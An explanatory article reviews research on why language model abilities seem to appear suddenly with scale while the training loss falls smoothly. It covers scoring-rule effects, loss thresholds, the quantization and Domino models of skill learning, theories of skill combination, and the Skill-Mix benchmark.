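# Why language model abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly

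## How can a model's loss fall smoothly while an ability appears suddenly?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that follows, over billions or trillions of tokens, and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the right token more probable. As developers have built larger models, the average quality of these predictions has improved regularly enough to forecast. Individual abilities have improved less regularly, and a family of models may fail at a task through several increases in size and then succeed after the next. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how sudden it really is.

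The *loss* is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text on average, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, which is 0 when $p = 1$, about 0.69 when $p = 1/2$, and about 2.3 when $p = 1/10$. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of text. Because text is partly unpredictable, the lowest possible loss is above zero. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds this minimum is its *excess loss*.

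*Scale* means the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give the standard relation between loss and the number of parameters $N$, with the amount of data held fixed:

$$\text{loss}(N) = E + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the floor, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The second term is a *power law*, which means that every tenfold increase in $N$ cuts the excess loss by the same fraction. If $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the cut is about 21%. The excess loss forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes only tiny deviations from such lines over several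 orders of magnitude.

Nothing in that formula mentions any particular task. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. In practice this means a score near chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it, so that nobody extrapolating from the smaller models would have foreseen the rise. (The word also has a looser sense. As CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out, every ability of a neural network is emergent if the term covers whatever nobody explicitly designed.)

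The best-known example is how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of models, did at adding two three-digit numbers. Ganguli and colleagues reported that every model below 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Leading models have long been able to do such sums routinely, but this sharp rise started the debate about sudden abilities.

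The scale at which an ability appears depends on the model as well as the task. On one arithmetic test, Wei and colleagues reported that the ability appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. A model's failure at one scale also doesn't reliably show what caused it. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

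Ganguli and colleagues compare the contrast between smooth loss and sudden abilities to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task accounts for a tiny fraction of all text, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss hardly moves. But this does not explain why addition should improve at 13 billion parameters rather than at 1 billion or 500 billion.

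### What "sudden" can mean

A curve can look sudden because of the scale of its horizontal axis. Charts of ability against model size usually space the sizes logarithmically, so that 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters are equally far apart. On a linear axis, the GPT-3 addition curve has no late upturn. Accuracy rises by roughly one percentage point per billion parameters between 6 and 13 billion, and by less than half a point per billion between 13 and 175 billion.

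An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because nobody tested models of intermediate size. In the addition example, the largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the second largest, and the line joining them on a chart is a guess about the models in between. The claim that the rise is strictly discontinuous is much stronger, because it means the score would jump however closely spaced the model sizes were. No finite set of models can prove that. Most of the dispute is about whether the rise is steep and whether anyone could have predicted it.

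Jumps across model sizes also differ from jumps during a single training run, and an explanation of one may not explain the other. The GPT-3 figures compare finished models, while other experiments test one model at successive checkpoints (copies saved during training). In some small networks, these tests reveal *grokking*, a sharp rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples.

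### The scoring rule

The simplest explanation puts the suddenness in the metric. Suppose a correct answer is $L$ tokens long and a grader gives credit only when every token is right, a rule known as exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent of one another, then

$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^{L}$$

For an answer of five tokens:

| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
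|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

A model that gets half its tokens right scores very low on exact match. Raising per-token accuracy $p$ by one percentage point raises exact match by about 0.3 points when $p$ is 0.5, and by about 4 points when $p$ is 0.95. Steady improvement in $p$ therefore produces a long flat stretch and then a climb, without any special event inside the model when the climb starts.

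Multiple-choice tests can also hide gradual improvement. The grader typically awards a point only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. On a two-option question, the model's probability for the correct answer can rise from 0.20 to 0.49 without changing the score, and a further rise to 0.51 earns the full point.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested predictions from this reasoning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They concede that tokens are not independent and use the formula as an approximation. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs with two metrics. Performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size under exact match, but gradually under token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer.

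They also enlarged the test sets. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so some of the flat stretch in published curves may appear only because the tests were too small to detect low accuracy. With more questions, every GPT-3 model they tested, including the small ones, scored above chance on both tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues drew their third line of evidence from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed there appeared under two metrics, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. They also made abilities look emergent where nobody had reported emergence. Small image-reconstruction networks improved smoothly with size, but when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. These results show that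 a metric can create the effect, but not that metrics created every reported case, and the paper explicitly leaves room for genuine emergence.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved among small models whose ordinary scores stayed near chance. They still thought the scoring rule was an incomplete explanation, partly because scores also jump on classification tasks, which don't require long answers where errors could compound. The all-or-nothing scoring of multiple-choice questions partly answers that objection.

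### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Critics have objected to the choice of replacement metric. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) use the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that outputs 2724 is one edit away from the right answer but off by 7,000. They also point out that the enlarged-test-set results are plotted on a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a rise from about 10% to nearly 100% look small.

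Both observations are correct, but the point about the axis is stronger. Although edit distance is a bad measure of arithmetic skill, the metric argument needs only that something about the outputs improves steadily before exact match does, and edit distance can show that. A tenfold rise in accuracy matters to anyone using the model, however smooth the underlying curve is. Jason Wei defended the original reports similarly, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), arguing that in arithmetic the right answer is what counts.

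A more direct test is to look for a jump under a continuous metric. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve benchmarks during training. On eight of them, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are collections of exam questions in English and Chinese, and one set of school mathematics problems in each language. The threshold was the same for all three model sizes, so a small model with enough training crossed it too.

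For MMLU and C-Eval they repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option still stayed flat while the loss was above the threshold and rose once the loss fell below it. The other metric, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. It fell before the loss reached the threshold, but no further than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of one quarter. A model can get that far merely by becoming less confident in wrong answers, so improvements in the Brier score need careful interpretation. The same caution applies to Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that LaMDA's apparent jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score.

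If performance starts to rise at a loss of $\eta$, the power law above gives the model size at which that happens:

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - E)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A small exponent makes this size very sensitive to the threshold. With $\alpha = 0.1$ again, a threshold 10% closer to the floor requires a model almost three times as large. Forecasts of when an ability will appear can therefore be poor even when the loss curve is smooth.

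In this experiment, the delayed start remains after the change of metric, but scores climb gradually once they rise above chance. The evidence for the threshold comes only from checkpoints within three long training runs, because the 28 further models that Du and colleagues trained, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens each, all stayed near chance on the four late-starting benchmarks. Using the threshold to explain jumps across finished models relies on the formula. The value of 2.2 is also not universal, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens.

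Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, found stronger evidence that the choice of metric doesn't fully explain sudden jumps. They mixed synthetic biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The researchers found sharp transitions as they varied that share and as they varied model size. The transitions remained when they measured the loss on the biographies directly, which involves no exact-match rule. Berti and colleagues also cover evidence that when training runs differ only in their random seed, some can make a jump in performance while others don't.

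However, in results summarised by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) found that none of twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that the 2022 definition describes. Sun and Wang analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard of open models, one with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and the other with 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores changed continuously with model size, often in wavy curves, and the gains became erratic beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier set and 84 billion on the harder one.

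This is strong evidence against treating sharp jumps as the normal effect of size, but weaker evidence about any one family of models. A leaderboard pools models with different training data and methods, and if each family jumped at a different size, the pooled curve would still look gradual. Pooling can also hide the effect of scale entirely. For leading models from many developers, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a clear rise with training computation on a test of graduate-level science questions, but no pattern on two mathematics tests.

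### What the formula takes for granted

The metric argument can explain the whole "sudden" rise in the old addition scores with one smooth power law for the loss. If we treat the answer as three tokens, the formula converts an exact-match score of 8% at 13 billion parameters to a per-token probability of about 0.43, and 80% at 175 billion to about 0.93. If the loss on those tokens follows a single power law through both points, the same curve gives an exact-match score of about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, in line with the reported figure of under 1%.

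That law is strange, however, because it requires the loss on the answer tokens to fall far faster than the average loss over all text. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the answer-token loss has to fall by a factor of about eleven, while the model grows by a factor of about thirteen. The formula $p^L$ doesn't explain why predictions of the digits of a sum improved so much faster than predictions of ordinary prose over this range, because $p$ is an input to the formula.

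## Could a smooth curve be the sum of many sudden gains?

GPT-3's unusually fast improvement at addition would make sense if networks learned in discrete pieces. Addition might depend on a few pieces that models acquire between 13 and 175 billion parameters, while predicting prose depends on a huge number of pieces that models of every size are still acquiring.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a mathematical theory on this idea. The pieces, which they call *quanta*, are indivisible units of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or a small algorithm, that a model either has or lacks. In this theory, the average loss looks smooth because it adds up many small, sudden gains.

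### From separate skills to a power law

The theory consists of three hypotheses:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta, and a model's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Greater scale takes it further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law.

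Rank the quanta from the most used to the least used. Quantum $k$ then helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$, the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta still has the higher loss on all the tokens that depend on later ones:

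$$\text{loss}(n) = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The floor is $a$, and the excess loss follows a power law, proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Assuming that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount simplifies the math but isn't essential. When Michaud and colleagues instead assumed that rarer quanta start from a higher loss, they got a power law with a logarithmic correction that matters less as $n$ grows.

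With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of learned quanta multiplies the excess loss by $2^{-0.4}$, a cut of about 24%. The $n$th quantum alone removes roughly a fraction $\alpha/n$ of the remaining excess, so the hundredth removes about 0.4%. The loss drops suddenly on the tokens that need that quantum, but the change in the average loss is too small to notice.

Relating quanta to scale requires further assumptions. If every quantum occupies the same number of parameters $C$, a network with $N$ parameters has room for $N/C$ quanta, and the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This is the standard relation between loss and model size, with the same exponent.

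For data, the theory assumes that a network needs at least $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of $D$ tokens contains about $Dp_k$ examples of quantum $k$, so the last quantum learned, the $n$th, satisfies $Dp_n = \tau$. Therefore $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the loss exponent is about 0.29, and the 100th quantum needs about 25 times as much data as the 10th ($10^{1.4}$). The exponent for training steps is the same if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

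In this theory, a skill therefore appears suddenly across model sizes when a model is large enough to hold it, and during training when the model has trained on enough examples of it.

### A toy task with 500 skills

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built *multitask sparse parity*, a task that satisfies the hypotheses by design. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The network has to learn the positions from examples. The subtask frequencies follow a power law, with $\alpha = 0.4$.

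Small networks trained on this task largely matched the theory. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, generally earlier for the more frequent subtasks, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as a power law. The same pattern appeared as network width or training data increased, with networks failing at each subtask below a rough threshold and succeeding above it.

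The exponents matched the theory less well. Rare subtasks took less time to learn than it predicts, and the exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29.

Each subtask is to compute the parity of three bits. Someone who knows only two of the bits can do no better than guess, because the third decides the answer. The subtasks are therefore indivisible by construction. The experiment shows that sudden gains *can* add up to a smooth power law, but not whether language has the same structure.

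### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues looked for that structure in Pythia, a suite of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting parameters that only convert tokens to and from numbers. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, so they excluded it from the estimate.

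The Pythia models' losses on individual tokens didn't separate into two groups the way they do in the toy task, where a network has either solved a subtask or is guessing. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but most of the average loss came from tokens the models gave a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1000.

Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics to classify tokens. The loss on a *monogenic* token depends on a single quantum, so it should drop sharply at one model size. The loss on a *polygenic* token depends on several quanta, and it falls a little each time a model acquires one of them. They found some tokens whose loss had a single sharp drop, but the loss on most tokens fell gradually over several model sizes, so those tokens would have to be polygenic.

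The hypothesis is hard to refute because almost any falling curve fits it if a sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline counts as many. The polygenic tokens also weaken the derivation, which assumes one quantum per token. Even the sharp drops are uncertain evidence, because the researchers had only one training run at each model size, and they note that some of the drops could be noise.

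A better test would identify the quanta without using the shape of the loss curves, and Michaud and colleagues made a first attempt. They used each token's *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss on that token changes as each parameter changes. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense. For instance, one contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

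If these groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law in the third hypothesis. Given the Pythia exponent of 0.083, group size should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08 on log-log axes. The researchers measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. The test is very weak, though they call the result encouraging. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.24$, and an uncertainty of 0.2 allows anything from 0.04 to 0.44. A tenfold larger model would cut the excess loss by 9% at the lower end of that range and by 64% at the upper end. On the toy task, where the true slope is −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

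Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that *everything* a model learns is discrete. A smooth underlying process, they say, might be a simpler explanation than a mass of polygenic tokens. They also acknowledge that extra parameters only add room in their theory, whereas real larger networks also learn more from the same data. The theory also treats quanta as independent, although some skills presumably build on others.

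The power law can also be explained without discrete skills. If the data vary continuously along a few dimensions, a larger network can approximate the pattern more finely, and its error falls as a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* uses percolation theory, which describes how randomly linked points form clusters, to derive both accounts from one model of data. In that model, a dataset consists either of one dominant, smoothly varying structure or of separate clusters with power-law sizes, which act as quanta. A power law in the average loss is not enough to show which of these describes text.

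### How the optimizer changes the timing

Some of the theory's errors about timing may come from the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu and colleagues, including Michaud, trained a network on two parity tasks, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Rapid progress on it began when the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the *Domino effect*.

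Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a skill with a tenth of the gradient improves at a tenth of the speed. Sign gradient descent moves every parameter by a fixed step and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. The common skill's gradient determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned that skill. That gradient then vanishes, and the network learns the rarer skill in full-sized steps. Adam, the optimizer used in the parity experiments, behaves somewhere between the two.

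Liu and colleagues describe this competition with an equation for $u_i$, the part of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn, which starts at 1 and falls to 0:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + w}$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of the skill, $\eta$ sets the overall speed, and $w$ represents movement wasted because of noise. Each skill improves according to its share of the total gradient. If $w$ is zero and each skill is far more common than the next, the network learns them one at a time, taking the same amount of time for each. In this case, called the *Domino model*, the 100th skill takes 10 times as long to arrive as the 10th, instead of 25 times, and the exponent for training steps is $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

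| | Quantization model | Domino model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy task: time to learn the 100th subtask, relative to the 10th | 25 times | 10 times | about 14 times |
| Toy task: exponent for training steps | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Pythia: exponent for training steps | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla: exponent for training steps or data | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 or 0.37 |

The last two rows start from the measured exponents for model size, 0.083 for Pythia and 0.34 for Chinchilla, a set of models from DeepMind. The Domino model does better than the quantization model on the toy task, but both predict faster progress than Pythia made. For Chinchilla, the original analysis gave an exponent of 0.28, close to the quantization model's prediction, and a later reanalysis of the same data gave 0.37, close to the Domino model's. These exponents are too uncertain to show which model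 is more accurate.

The strict ordering in the Domino model also fits poorly with the power law in the third hypothesis. The equation above implies that $u_2 = u_1^{\,p_2/p_1}$. If one skill is a tenth as common as another, the network has already learned 37% of the rarer skill by the time it has learned 99% of the common one. Far down a power-law list, neighbouring skills have almost equal frequencies. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the 101st skill is 98.6% as common as the 100th, so the network would learn the two almost simultaneously. This matches Liu and colleagues' simulations, in which the network learned skills clearly one after another only for the first few skills, and only when the frequencies fell steeply.

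They also simulated a network with more skills than parameters, in which improving one skill can help or harm others. With frequencies proportional to $1/k$, the quantization and Domino models both give an exponent of zero for model size. The simulation gave 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's exponent. Skills in this simulation improve gradually and sometimes get worse, so separate skills can produce a smooth scaling law even if they aren't all-or-nothing.

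### Jumps hidden within a training run

The problem with polygenic tokens is that several gains may blend into one gradual curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate them by asking which changes in the parameters caused each fall in the loss. Between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on a token $x$ is approximately

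$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_{b} \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of parameters at checkpoint $t$ and each $b$ is a direction in which the parameters can move. Each term multiplies the slope of the loss along one direction by the distance the parameters moved along it. (The full method adds a correction for curvature.) The researchers chose directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply, and then grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways along the same direction.

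They first tested the method on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position in the answer, but not by whether the addition required carrying a one. In the group with the most carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved it, compared with 97% when they grouped tokens by direction. The network had evidently learned something specific to carrying that did not show up in the ordinary loss curves.

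A 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia gave similar results for grammar. Of the 26 directions the researchers kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

This is better evidence that skills are learned separately than that they are learned suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. Their count of hidden breakthroughs therefore shows when groups of tokens improved, but is little evidence of how abruptly they did. Some of the plotted curves do change sharply, but the researchers also assume that a direction in the parameters corresponds to a skill, and they have tried the method only on networks with three layers.

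### Do skills come in a fixed order?

According to the second hypothesis, different models should learn the same skills in roughly the same order. Emmy Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) on open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of training. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They noted when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each task.

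The models learned the skills in a consistent order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64, even between models trained on different data. Copying came early, then simple changes to words, and later translation, with multistep arithmetic among the last. The agreement dropped substantially when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed threshold. They argue, reasonably, that a weak model can come close to its own best score and still be bad at the task, but the drop shows that the result depends on how one defines learning a skill.

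Emmy Liu and colleagues also propose that skills build on one another, which the quantization model leaves out. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than the tasks it combines. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 it emerged before both. The scoring rule alone could produce this pattern, which weakens it as evidence that skills depend on one another. If a model does each of two steps correctly 85% of the time, independently, it gets both right about 72% of the time. It then passes the 80% threshold for emergence on each step but not on the combination, even if learning the steps does not help it learn the combination.

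Another result suggests that composite tasks involve more than their parts. The researchers could predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training by using other tasks that produced similar internal activity in the model. The predictions were much worse when the researchers used only simple tasks, with the average error rising by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Competition for room

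Competition between skills for limited capacity could also explain why the models in Gu and colleagues' experiment memorised so few synthetic biographies when these were a small share of the training text. If a network has room for $N/C$ quanta and fills it with the most useful ones, it leaves out every fact whose frequency falls below a cutoff, however long training lasts. A minimum number of examples cannot explain the poor memorisation, because the models saw each fact thousands of times.

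Under the quantization model, this cutoff is proportional to $N^{-(\alpha+1)}$. With the Pythia exponent, doubling a language model's size would lower the cutoff by slightly more than half. Increasing either the share of biographies or the model's size could therefore put the facts above the cutoff, which would explain both sharp transitions that Gu and colleagues found.

Knowledge of the synthetic biographies appears suddenly only because their facts have similar frequencies and so cross the cutoff together. Facts in ordinary text range from very common to extremely rare, so a growing model would learn them a few at a time. The same cutoff would then produce a gradual improvement in general knowledge.

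## Is an emergent ability new, or a combination of existing ones?

Understanding even one sentence usually takes several skills at once. The quantization model assigns each token to a single quantum, so it leaves out abilities that combine several skills. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) predict that language models improve at combinations of skills almost as fast as at the separate skills, even if most of those combinations never appeared in the training text. If so, a model could gain a new ability by combining skills it already had.

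### A graph of skills and texts

The theory starts from a graph with skills on one side and short texts on the other. A line joins each text to every skill that a reader needs to understand it. One such text is Terry Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve pronouns, understand "because" and know that demonstrations can turn violent. For simplicity, the theory assumes that every text requires the same number of skills, $k$, drawn at random from the full list.

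Multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", test whether a model understands a text. A model's *competence* on a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill. Competence can take any value between 0 and 1, unlike a quantum, which a model either has or lacks. A wrong answer counts against all $k$ skills the text requires, even if only one caused the error, so this measure tends to underestimate the model.

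Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text. A person who understands Winograd's sentence has no doubt about the answer, so if a model gives each group a probability of one half, its entire loss of 0.69 on the question is excess loss. A model that can't resolve pronouns should also predict the surrounding text less accurately.

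Suppose the average loss on the questions is 0.05 per text, and a serious mistake is one that brings a text's loss to 0.5 or more. Then at most 10% of texts can contain a serious mistake, because if 10% of the texts had a loss of 0.5, they would account for the whole average.

Those mistakes could fall in any 10% of the texts, including the 10% that would damage the most skills. The main theorem shows that random mixing limits the damage. Each bad text involves $k$ randomly drawn skills, so the mistakes can't pile up on too many skills at once. If a fraction $\theta$ of texts contain serious mistakes, then for at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of skills, no more than a fraction $\beta\theta$ of the texts that require them do. This holds whenever

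$$k\,\theta\, D(\alpha\beta \,\|\, \alpha) > H(\theta)$$

where $H(\theta) = -\theta\log\theta - (1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)$ and $D(q\,\|\,\alpha) = q\log\frac{q}{\alpha} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\alpha}$. The right side grows with the number of ways to choose the bad texts. The left side grows as it becomes less likely that random lines would link those texts to the same few skills. With $k = 8$ and $\theta = 0.1$, for example, at least 80% of skills have serious mistakes in no more than about 31% of their texts.

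### From single skills to combinations

For the effect of scale, Arora and Goyal use the scaling law of the Chinchilla models, in which ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data roughly halve the excess loss. The loss per text falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and at most 5% of texts contain a serious mistake. If we now join the texts at random in pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain one. Each pair of texts involves $2k$ random skills, which we can treat as $k$ random pairs of skills. The theorem therefore gives the larger model the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller model had for single skills. Every further tenfold increase doubles the size of the combinations it covers:

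| Parameters and data | Loss per text | Texts with a serious mistake | Guarantee covers | Number of these among 10,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.05 | at most 10% | single skills | 10,000 |
| 10× | 0.025 | at most 5% | pairs | 50 million |
| 100× | 0.0125 | at most 2.5% | sets of four | about 4 × 10¹⁴ |

No training corpus could contain most of the sets of four skills. Suppose a corpus has a trillion tokens, divided into passages of 100 tokens that each require eight skills. Each passage then contains 70 sets of four, and the 10 billion passages together contain at most 7 × 10¹¹, less than 0.2% of the total. A model that is competent on most sets of four must therefore handle combinations it has never seen.

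This conclusion assumes that mistakes fall in proportion to excess loss. Arora and Goyal prove only a weaker link. If the excess loss at some word is $\epsilon$, there is a two-option question about that word that the model gets wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. If mistakes followed this square root, halving them would take two tenfold increases in scale instead of one.

The assumption that texts mix skills at random is also doubtful, because addition presumably occurs alongside reading numbers far more often than alongside irony. Arora and Goyal extend the theory to separate bodies of text, such as science and everyday prose, but they can't predict how fast the loss will fall in each. GPT-3's addition scores depend on this rate, because the loss on the digits of a sum had to fall much faster than the average loss.

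We also can't tell from the theorem which skills a model will have. In the example above, the model could fall short on 2,000 of the 10,000 skills, and addition could be one of them. The theorem applies only to texts like those in the training data.

The theory predicts that competence improves gradually with scale rather than jumping, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Their theory is better at explaining why larger models can do so many new things than why any one ability should appear suddenly.

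### Adding a threshold

In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) get a true threshold by changing how skills combine. They treat two skills as linked if the skills occur together often enough in the training text. They then assume that links carry over, so a language model that can combine skill A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. The model can therefore do a task if a chain of links connects all the skills the task requires.

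When links form at random, the average number of links per skill, $c$, determines how many skills are connected. Below $c = 1$, the network consists of small, separate clusters. Above it, one large cluster contains a substantial fraction $\gamma$ of all skills, where

$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-c\gamma}$$

This fraction is 0 at $c = 1$, about 58% at $c = 1.5$ and 94% at $c = 3$. For a task that requires $m$ skills, accuracy is at least $\gamma^m$. With four skills, this lower bound is 0, 12% and 78% at the same three values of $c$. More training text adds links, so steady growth in data can produce a long stretch of failure followed by rapid improvement.

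Nayak and Varshney also give skills different levels of difficulty, each with its own threshold. If a task draws on many levels, the separate jumps blend into a smooth rise. If the levels fall into distinct groups, accuracy rises in steps with plateaus between them.

The threshold depends on the assumption that links carry over through chains of any length. When the large cluster first forms, many of its skills are connected only by long chains, and a model that can combine neighbouring skills may not be able to combine those at opposite ends of a chain. The accuracy curves in the paper are also calculated from chosen settings, not measured in language models.

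### Testing combinations directly

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can combine skills on request. The researchers picked $k$ skills and one topic at random from lists of 101 language skills and 100 topics, then asked a model to write about the topic in at most $k-1$ sentences, using all $k$ skills. One prompt asked for two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a *modus ponens* argument (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). To get full marks, a text had to use all the skills, stay on topic, keep to the length limit and make sense. The researchers counted the best of three attempts.

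The table shows how often models earned full marks, followed by the average share of the requested skills they got credit for. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% / 96% | 68% / 88% | 52% / 88% | 36% / 86% | 29% / 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% / 75% | 20% / 59% | 8% / 54% | 4% / 51% | not tested |
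| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% / 62% | 2% / 46% | 0% / 44% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% / 37% | 0% / 25% | 0% / 23% | not tested | not tested |

The ability to combine four skills looks emergent if we count only full marks, which rise from 0% for the larger LLaMA-2 model to 52% for GPT-4. But the share of the four skills demonstrated only doubles, from 44% to 88%. Much of the apparent jump therefore comes from the scoring rule, as it does with exact match in arithmetic.

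Scores also depend on which model does the grading. LLaMA-2 70B's score on three skills rose from 2% to 47% when it graded itself. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 a more accurate grader in spot checks, but noticed that it had a smaller bias in favour of models from its own family.

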